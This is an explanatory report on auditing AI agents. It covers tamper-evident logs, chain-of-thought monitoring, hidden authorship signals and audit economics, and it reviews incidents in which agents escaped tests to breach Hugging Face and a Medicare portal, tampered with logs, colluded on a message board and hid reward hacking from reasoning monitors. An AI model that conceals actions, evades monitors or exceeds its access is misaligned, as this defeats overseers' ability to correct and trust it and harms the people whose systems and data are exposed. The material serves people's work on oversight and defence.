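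### Finding the author when the log is gone

After someone pastes an agent's text into an email, the only evidence of authorship may be a statistical signal that the model embedded in the text while generating it. Nian, Cao and colleagues call this method *implicit execution tracing*.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score and then choosing among them, with higher scores more likely to win. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words. An auditor who has all the keys can calculate a value x(j, a), which measures how well the token at position j fits the pattern of agent a. A single token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages the values over a window of 64 tokens:

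f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+63, a)] / 64

The average tends to be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and stays close to zero for the others. The software assigns each passage to the agent with the highest average and looks for the points where that agent changes. If the window is much shorter, chance affects the average too much, and if it is much longer, it mixes passages by different agents. In the researchers' tests, accuracy was highest with a window of 64 tokens.

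With the hidden signal, the method's token accuracy was 81.8% to 86.7%. GPT-5-mini, which saw only the text, reached 19% to 32%. A statistical method that compared passages with a profile of each agent reached 73% to 77% without any hidden signal. It was the best alternative that needed no preparation of the model, and the signal added between 5 and 12 percentage points over it.

The much lower figure for agent-level attribution, 21.5% to 24.5%, measures how often Llama 3.1 8B identified the agent that had caused a failure, after the researchers removed all agent names from the Who&When transcripts and used the hidden signal to restore them. Even on intact transcripts with the signal, the model scored only 33% to 54%, so most of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of identifying the responsible agent. With the names removed and no signal, it scored 0% to 4%, but that comparison overstates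 the method's benefit, because the model had no names to choose from.

The method works only if the agents embed the signal as they write. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against someone who tries to remove or forge the signal. Even rewriting that isn't meant to remove the signal weakens it. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points. A company that rents a model would also need the provider's help, because the method changes how the model chooses tokens.

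### The model's written reasoning

The tool calls alone don't show why the agent switched to the managers' list after the mail rule blocked its first email. The log might make the reason clear if it includes the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the agent wrote "The briefing is meant for managers", that would suggest an honest correction, while "The rule doesn't check the managers' list" would suggest that it was trying to get past the rule.

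There is good evidence that such reasoning is worth keeping. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of another model, o3-mini, during programming tasks. GPT-4o looked for reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They note that public incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports, usually lack records of agents' reasoning.

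But the reasoning is text that the model generates, and it may not describe the process that produced the action. It may leave out a consideration that mattered or include one that did not. According to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, research at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. This finding is more reassuring for a difficult calculation than for the briefing, where a capable model could match the survey comment to a name without writing down any steps.

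Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's reasoning. In the results, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

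In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in the other run, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of training any production model. Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, and has urged other companies to keep reasoning transparent too.

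The change affects how much an auditor can infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent took one, and that agents never mention a shortcut they didn't take. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the auditor's estimate should fall to 1.2% at Google's starting rate but only to 3.9% at the final rate. An explicit plan to evade the rule would be much stronger evidence, because a model has little reason to write down a plan it isn't considering. The auditor should still check whether the agent carried it out.

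How much trust the reasoning deserves also depends on the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Google's report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. An auditor may therefore learn years later that a model's reasoning was unreliable, which is another reason to record the exact version.

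Companies should store the reasoning from the original run, and mark it as a summary if the provider returns only that. Asking the agent later why it sent an email is a poor substitute, because the model would write a new explanation from whatever records it received, much as an outsider would.

### Running the agent again

If the log contains every input and output, an investigator can step through the original run without using the model. This replay is reliable, but it shows only what the log contains. To find out whether the agent would do the same thing again, the investigator has to run the model again on the same input.

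One obstacle is that models usually choose each token partly at random, and one different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call and a different outcome. Fixing the random seed helps if the provider allows it, but small rounding differences between computers can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. A single rerun therefore proves little. If the investigator reruns the briefing 20 times and it never names the author, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, or about one disclosure every seven weeks for a weekly briefing. If 15 of the 20 reruns name the author, the company knows that the original disclosure was not a rare accident, but it still does not know what happened inside the model that Monday.

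Outside data also changes before the investigation. The staff directory will have new entries, and the company may have deleted the survey comment. The harness should answer the agent's tool calls from stored copies, which also stops the rerun from sending the email again. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If it requests a fourth file the original agent never opened, the harness has no stored answer, and from that point the investigator is studying a different run. The same limits apply when an investigator removes one source and reruns the agent to see whether that source mattered.

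Finally, the model itself may no longer be available. If a company rents its model, the provider may retire the version that was used, leaving only the stored log of the original run. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the exact version.

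## How can the log be protected from alteration?

When a rerun is impossible, the log may be the only evidence of what the briefing agent did that Monday. It's good evidence only if nobody has altered it or an investigator can detect any changes.

### Who might change the log

An outsider who breaks into the company's systems will want to remove the traces of the break-in. An administrator can open the log with their everyday access rights and might add an approval that nobody gave. An agent that can edit its own log could do damage without a hostile goal, for example by deleting old logs when instructed to free up disk space.

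When each attacker gained access matters for the defences below. Entries written before the outsider gained access came from an uncompromised system, but the administrator may have had full control since the first entry.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes an agent log that makes tampering visible. It lists four things an intruder can do to a log: edit an entry, delete entries, change their order, or keep two versions and show different ones to different people, which it calls equivocation. For example, the company could show its regulator a log in which someone approved the briefing email, and show the employee who complained a log without the approval.

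### Storage outside the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to send every entry to a second machine with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. The agent's credentials should allow nothing beyond adding entries. This stops the agent, and any outsider who controls only the agent's machine, from altering earlier entries. An administrator who can switch the restriction off can still alter them, and append-only storage gives people outside the company no way to check whether that happened. It can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data.

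An entry is exposed until it reaches the second machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this delay in logs of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Many loggers place entries in a queue and write them to disk later. An attacker who gains full control of the machine quickly enough can alter the evidence of the attack while it is still in the queue. Some designs prevent this by making the program wait until each entry has been sent to a separate hardware device, but this slows the machine down and requires special equipment.

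Protecting the log is easier for an agent than for a busy server, which can produce thousands of system calls a second. An agent usually waits seconds for the model between tool calls, so its harness has time to wait for the second machine to confirm each entry.

### Linking the entries

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect changes afterwards, even if it can't prevent them. Most designs use hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

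In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ record_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. The table shows three entries from the briefing run, with invented four-character hashes. Suppose an administrator later changes "blocked" in the second record to "cancelled by the manager", so that the email to the managers no longer looks like a second attempt to get past a rule.

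| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the staff survey | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Email to the whole company, blocked | b7c0 | 91d4 |
| 3 | Email to 640 managers, accepted | 5e92 | 0c6b |

If the administrator changes only the record, an auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 91d4 for the second entry but finds b7c0 in the log. If the administrator also replaces b7c0 with 91d4, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the log still has 5e92 but the recomputed hash is 0c6b. If the administrator replaces that too, every check passes. The hash function is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards.

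A hash chain on its own therefore detects only accidents and careless tampering. But the last hash depends on the entire history, so anyone who wrote down 5e92 on Monday can detect a change to any of the three records, however carefully the administrator rebuilt the chain. Without a saved copy of that hash, nobody can tell that someone has cut off the end of the log, because the first two records still form a valid chain if the administrator deletes the third.

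Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The check caught all ten reorderings, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last event because there was no later entry to check them against. These results assume that the intruder leaves the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who rebuilt the chain would go undetected at every position.

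The same weakness affects a tool that records how organisations develop and approve their models. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that covers a model from training through deployment to monitoring. The log includes human decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a normal control, and records who made them and why. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank needs to know which version was running, with which settings, and who had approved it.

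Ojewale and colleagues' open-source Python library writes these events to a file with a SHA-256 chain and can report the first entry that doesn't match. They write that replaying the chain confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor has a later hash from another source. The library can record a hash of each request to a running model and each response, along with the delay between them, but not an agent's tool calls. It could show who approved the briefing agent's model, but not which files the agent opened.

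### Signatures and keys that change

To stop an intruder from rebuilding the chain, the logger can add a digital signature to each entry using a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. An intruder who copies the log file but not the key cannot produce valid signatures for altered entries.

An administrator who has the signing key can change an entry and sign it again. If the company keeps its own key, a third party can verify that the company signed the log, but not that it signed only one version. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only logs and hash chains, to signatures, which they place highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking overrates signatures when the company holds the key. Still, most systems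 have much weaker protection. Only two of the approaches in their survey had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

An intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key, and could use it to rewrite entries from before the break-in. *Forward security* prevents this. The logger uses each key once, computes the next one with a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 can compute all later keys from that entry's key, but not the earlier ones. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property for audit logs in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a well-known log design of this kind in 1999.

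Nitro, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, uses the idea for system calls on Linux. It computes a tag for each entry, a short value that depends on the entry and the current key, and combines all the tags into a running total:

T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ G(K_i, record_i)

G computes the tag, K_i is the key for entry i, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The auditor has the secret starting values, so can recompute all the keys and check whether the total matches the log. Nitro adds each tag to the total and erases its key inside the operating system's kernel at the moment of the system call. Both steps are therefore complete for the attack's own system calls before the attacker gains full control.

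The running total also protects the end of the log. To delete the last 50 entries undetected, an attacker would need the total from before those entries, and would need the erased keys to calculate it. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its old tags unencrypted next to the entries, so an attacker could delete recent entries and put an old tag back. Nitro saves the total only occasionally and encrypts it. The auditor can use these saved totals to find out how much of the beginning of an altered log is still intact. Nitro can therefore detect a missing end without a recent hash from outside, but it still depends on the auditor's starting values, which are kept outside the machine.

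Forward security doesn't help against an administrator who controlled the machine from the beginning and copied the first key. In a design like Nitro's, the auditor also has the secrets needed to forge a log, so a matching total would not settle a dispute between the auditor and the company. Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk either, so Zhao and colleagues consider special storage hardware a useful complement.

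Speed matters for these systems because an overloaded logger discards entries. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%. A log missing most of its entries is of little use to an investigator, even if the rest are authentic. Nitro's processing overhead was also lower, by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and 2 to 10 with ordinary programs.

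Before computing the tags, a faster version called Nitro-R drops entries that repeat within a second. In the stress tests, it removed 88% of redundant entries. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original version for financial systems, governments and others who need a more complete log. Both versions monitor 68 kinds of system call. Like other logs at that level, they do not show why the agent acted.

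### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

To check a single entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor needs every later record. For an early entry in a log of a million records, the auditor would have to read nearly the whole log, including records about people unrelated to the complaint.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the software computes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), then hashes those two results together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, computes H(c ‖ d), hashes H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d) together, and checks whether the result matches the root.

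This proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those hashes take up 640 bytes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out in 2009 how to use such trees for tamper-evident logs. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

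The employee who complained could therefore verify the entry for the briefing email without seeing anyone else's records. But this kind of proof cannot show that an entry is absent, so an auditor still needs all the entries from that run to establish that nobody approved the email. And if the company can replace the root after changing the log, it can produce a valid proof for a forged entry.

### Publishing the latest hash

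The remaining step, called *anchoring*, is to give the latest hash or root to someone the company doesn't control. After that, the company can't change the entries covered by that hash or root without causing a mismatch. Anchoring also exposes equivocation, because two versions of the log have different roots. In the tests of Agent Flight Recorder, every check confined to a single log missed all ten attempts to create a second version, while comparing the log with the published roots caught all ten.

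The outside party learns nothing about the contents, because it receives only a hash. It could be an auditing firm, a timestamping service or a public log that many organisations monitor. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Their software builds a Merkle tree for each batch of events, hashes its root M_t together with the published value for the previous batch, and publishes the result:

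R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the log. Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries unprotected for longer. The researchers estimated the costs for 100,000 entries at a rate of one per second, on Ethereum itself and on a Layer 2 network, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum.

| Entries per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a Layer 2 network |
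|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar amounts will vary. The recorder adds very little delay. With all protections on, it took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare a blockchain transaction, but a company could run that step in the background.

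For an agent that seldom runs, the harness should anchor the log by publishing a hash at the end of every run rather than after a fixed number of entries. If the briefing agent logs five actions a week, a batch of 100 takes 20 weeks to fill. The complaint would arrive long before then, while the administrator could still rewrite the run unnoticed.

A blockchain is also more than most companies need. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on one. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. They did not test the alternatives, but their reasoning is sound. The staffing company could send a hash to its outside auditors every evening at almost no cost.

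A published hash proves that the matching entries existed in that form when the outside party received it, but it doesn't preserve them. If the company loses the log, the hash shows only that a log once existed. A company could also delay publication while it edits recent entries, so somebody has to notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive.

### False and missing entries

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the harness records "approved by the personnel manager" when nobody approved the email, the false entry still gets a valid hash and signature and is included in the published root. After a break-in, the intruder can also write new entries with valid proofs. More frequent anchoring only shortens the period in which the intruder can change existing entries.

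The methods can't show that the log is complete either. Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness is not a goal of their recorder. If the agent sends the briefing through a script that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and no gap in its numbering. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but they haven't built it. An easier check is to compare the log with the mail server's, provided that the same administrator doesn't control both.

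Agent Flight Recorder also omits the model's written reasoning by design. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and may contain private material, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder stores the proposed action, the rules applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects, along with the sources, software and delegation behind the action. In one test, a search of plain logs for a policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's structured fields returned only the correct one. Without the reasoning, though, an investigator would lose a clue to why the agent switched to the managers' list. A company could store the reasoning separately and put only its hash in the protected log.

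### Why more audits can leave violations better hidden

A protected log deters misconduct only if someone reads it. Reading everything is expensive, so a company might audit a random sample of runs. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to study what happens when the agent knows about these audits and can tamper with the evidence. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting the command history or by working in a part of the system with less logging. The company chooses how often to audit and how large the penalty is, which for an AI agent could be points deducted from its training score.

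A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the main result. An agent gains 0 points from authorised behaviour and 10 from a violation, but loses 40 if an audit finds evidence of the violation. The agent also loses 4 points for the effort of hiding a violation, which leaves enough evidence for only one audit in four to succeed.

| Share of runs audited | Expected value of an open violation | Expected value of a hidden violation | What the agent does | Chance of getting caught |
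|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | Violates openly | 10% |
| 20% | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 | Violates and hides it | 5% |

Doubling the audits halves the chance of catching this agent, but it does deter others. An agent with only 5 points to gain would violate openly at the lower audit rate and behave at the higher one. A company that tracked only the violations it caught would see a large improvement, partly because fewer agents misbehaved and partly because the rest had become harder to catch.

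The company would have to audit 60% of runs to deter the first agent. If every audit found the evidence, even when the agent tried to hide it, 25% would be enough. If the penalty were ten times as large, these figures would fall to 6% and 2.5%. But if the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up the same 4 points, it would still gain 6 points from a hidden violation, however often the company audited and however large the penalty was. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no combination of audits and penalties deters every agent. The company then has to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

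This is the best reason to store logs outside the agent's reach and publish their hashes. Both measures make it much harder to benefit from rewriting the record, but neither prevents an agent from acting where its actions aren't recorded.

Besides durable evidence, rare audits work in the model only if the agent can't find out beforehand which runs the company will audit, and if the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Suppose the agent in the example can learn the audit schedule for 2 points. It can then limit its misbehavior to runs that nobody will check, and the company would have to audit 80% of runs to make this unprofitable, whatever the penalty. The company should therefore choose which runs to audit after they finish, when the agent can no longer use the information.

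Gans and Holden model an agent that weighs penalties consistently and must give up something to conceal its actions. They acknowledge that both assumptions can fail for AI. A penalty that exists only on paper may not change what an agent prefers, and an agent that uses its provider's computers to conceal its actions may give up nothing.

Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents tried to disguise their command records, but the evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden instead see weaknesses in the penalty, because the agents expected to lose at most their credit for the task, and in the grading method, because OpenAI had fixed it in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

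## What have real incidents shown about agent logs?

### A file name missing from the entry

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file for an employee without naming it in the company's audit log, as it should have. Nobody had tampered with the log. Korman works at Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, and was only trying to make Copilot produce audit records for a product test. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he reports that users who told Copilot to leave out the link to a file also kept the file out of the log, and that the same gap could arise by chance.

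Korman calls the resulting log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a narrower gap, in which the log had an entry for the conversation but the entry lacked the file's name. On that description, coverage was intact but fidelity was poor. Neither account gives a cause, but the effect of the link suggests that the software compiled its list of files from the answer it showed the user rather than from the files it had opened. If so, it would be safer to write the entry when the software opens the file, before the model composes anything.

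The list of sources is the most important log field for finding out what an agent combined. If the personnel manager had asked Copilot to leave links out of the staffing briefing, the log might have shown a conversation at 07:02 but none of the three sources.

Microsoft changed Copilot's behaviour within days and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. It rated the fault "important" but issued no CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same fault about a year earlier.

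In a single independent test after the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary without a link, and the audit record listed the files. The fix can't add the missing file names to older entries, and a customer who doesn't know about the fault may read an entry without files as proof that Copilot opened none. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because nobody had altered the entries.

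### Changes that left no entry

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents (Knowles, 2026, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*). Its researchers created an agent, made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged by default, waited 24 hours and compared the log with what they had done. The log had no entries for four kinds of action: changing who must log in to use the agent, changing the settings for its conversation log, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

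These gaps were worse in combination. Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, switched off the conversation log, published the result and then questioned the agent from outside as an anonymous visitor. Microsoft's usual record of Copilot interactions wouldn't have covered that conversation either, because the software creates it only for logged-in users. Knowles describes this as a possibility and doesn't report an actual attack.

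Microsoft reliably fixed the logging of only two of the four events. Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and in October its researchers confirmed that all four events appeared in the log. By 13 November, the two most important events, changes to the login requirement and to the conversation log, had stopped appearing consistently. Microsoft planned another fix for mid-January, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but the events were still unreliable when Knowles published the findings eight days later.

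A company that checked its log in October would have found it complete, but that conclusion would have been wrong a month later. Datadog's test consists of performing a known action and then looking for its entry in the log. The test is easy enough to repeat after every update and does not require the provider's help.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

In July 2026, agents left OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Missing log entries had little to do with the incident, and OpenAI's staff and tools had noticed related behaviour since May. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

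| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service under heavy use by agents | Responders rebuilt the service and withdrew the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
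| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, which had reached its production systems between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared their findings |

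The monitoring tool worked on 27 June. Responders traced its alert to the right test, found the message board, and let the run continue for reasons OpenAI doesn't give. A cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert from one is easy to dismiss. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

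Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could work out what the intruder had done, but didn't know which model was behind the agents. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline from the company, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Investigators rebuilt it by matching Hugging Face's logs with those from a sandbox the agents had used. The timeline includes only the actions they could recover, and it isn't known how many others left no trace.

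OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know whom they had attacked, while Hugging Face could see the effects of the attack and had not identified its source. The credentials linked the two companies' evidence. When OpenAI reported the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

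### What shared credentials do to attribution

Until early July, many research workloads at OpenAI shared one credential for an internal software service, so the credential could identify the group of workloads behind a request but not the individual agent. Outside OpenAI, the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto the internet. The agents also passed credentials to one another, so two log entries with the same credential could come from different agents.

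The same copying helped investigators link the two investigations, because identical credentials appeared in both companies' evidence. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft would create such a link deliberately, with an identifier that follows a task from one company to the next. But an agent that uses a leaked credential bypasses the delegation the identifier is meant to record, so investigators of incidents like this one will probably still depend on accidental matches.

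Separate transcripts for each agent were far more informative than the credentials. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 of them, including the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Some agents tried to tamper with logs, but the reviewers did not see them change the source transcripts. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the review did not cover the quality of the company's own investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what in May and June.

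### A new rule for responders

Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

OpenAI has since changed how its staff should respond to an alert. Its monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas the run in June continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

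According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what the incident looked like. An earlier page would also have achieved little if its recipient had made the same decision as the on-call staff did in June.

### A log too large to read

The July investigation turned up signs of other incidents, and OpenAI began searching its older records. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a 25 September Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, according to a person briefed on the review. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the work to take months.

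Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, a person reading without a break would need 66 million years to get through them. OpenAI is using AI to search the records month by month, back to November 2025, which is possible only because the company kept the logs that long.

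Some incidents did not involve a break-in. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) describes 53 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses some customers' data for training. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted them, which is one of the first things an audit trail should establish. Before it uses such data, the company removes names and contact details to make items hard to trace to their owners. This protects users from the agents, but it may also make it harder to tell a user that an agent has published their picture.

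Investigators' findings also depend on what kind of incident they think they are investigating. Mills reports that OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a cybersecurity breach, and only later as part of a wider pattern of models using unacceptable strategies on difficult tasks. Investigators looking for break-ins could easily miss an agent that posts a picture. Reuters reported that company lawyers had discouraged investigators from widening the search, but OpenAI denies this.

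Outsiders found many of the incidents first, and in several cases OpenAI had not noticed the activity for months. One group of investigators found that agents had been using a mostly defunct German wiki to exchange tactics for cheating on tasks. The research organisation Transluce found other incidents, though OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already examining. These researchers had no access to OpenAI's 50 petabytes of data and worked from the much smaller set of traces that agents left on other people's websites.

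The number of incidents is still in dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack but also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators and made only 27 public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), which cites NBC News. The increase since September may reflect new discoveries, a broader definition of an incident, or both.

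### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to find the incident in its records and at least another 29 to tell the agency. It sent the notification to an inbox for security tips from the public, where agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the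 email.

Services Australia did not itself detect the OpenAI agent's access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. Even a complete server log might not have identified the agent, because the agent used no private account or password.

OpenAI's description of the incident also changed. In its email, the company said its review had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, summarised in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials but no individual patient records. It is unclear whether the initial search was incomplete or OpenAI misread the results. An agency that relied on the email might have left exposed passwords unchanged for another 18 days.

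### What automated review adds and where it errs

In automated log review, a model reads the records to find, group or explain suspicious actions. Hugging Face used a model to sort security signals, which helped to detect the intrusion, and then used agents to read the full log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days.

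Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. These refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the log's credentials inside the company. Organisations that expect to use AI in an investigation should test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

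OpenAI already had an automated reviewer when the first warning signs appeared. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that examined the tool calls and reasoning of the company's internal programming agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. But according to OpenAI's report, such monitoring had concentrated on programming work rather than research workloads, where the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran.

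A reviewer also finds behaviour it has been told to look for much more easily than new kinds. OpenAI writes that its searches for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident improved with hindsight. This helps find more cases of the same kind, but it gives little indication of how many unfamiliar ones the searches still miss.

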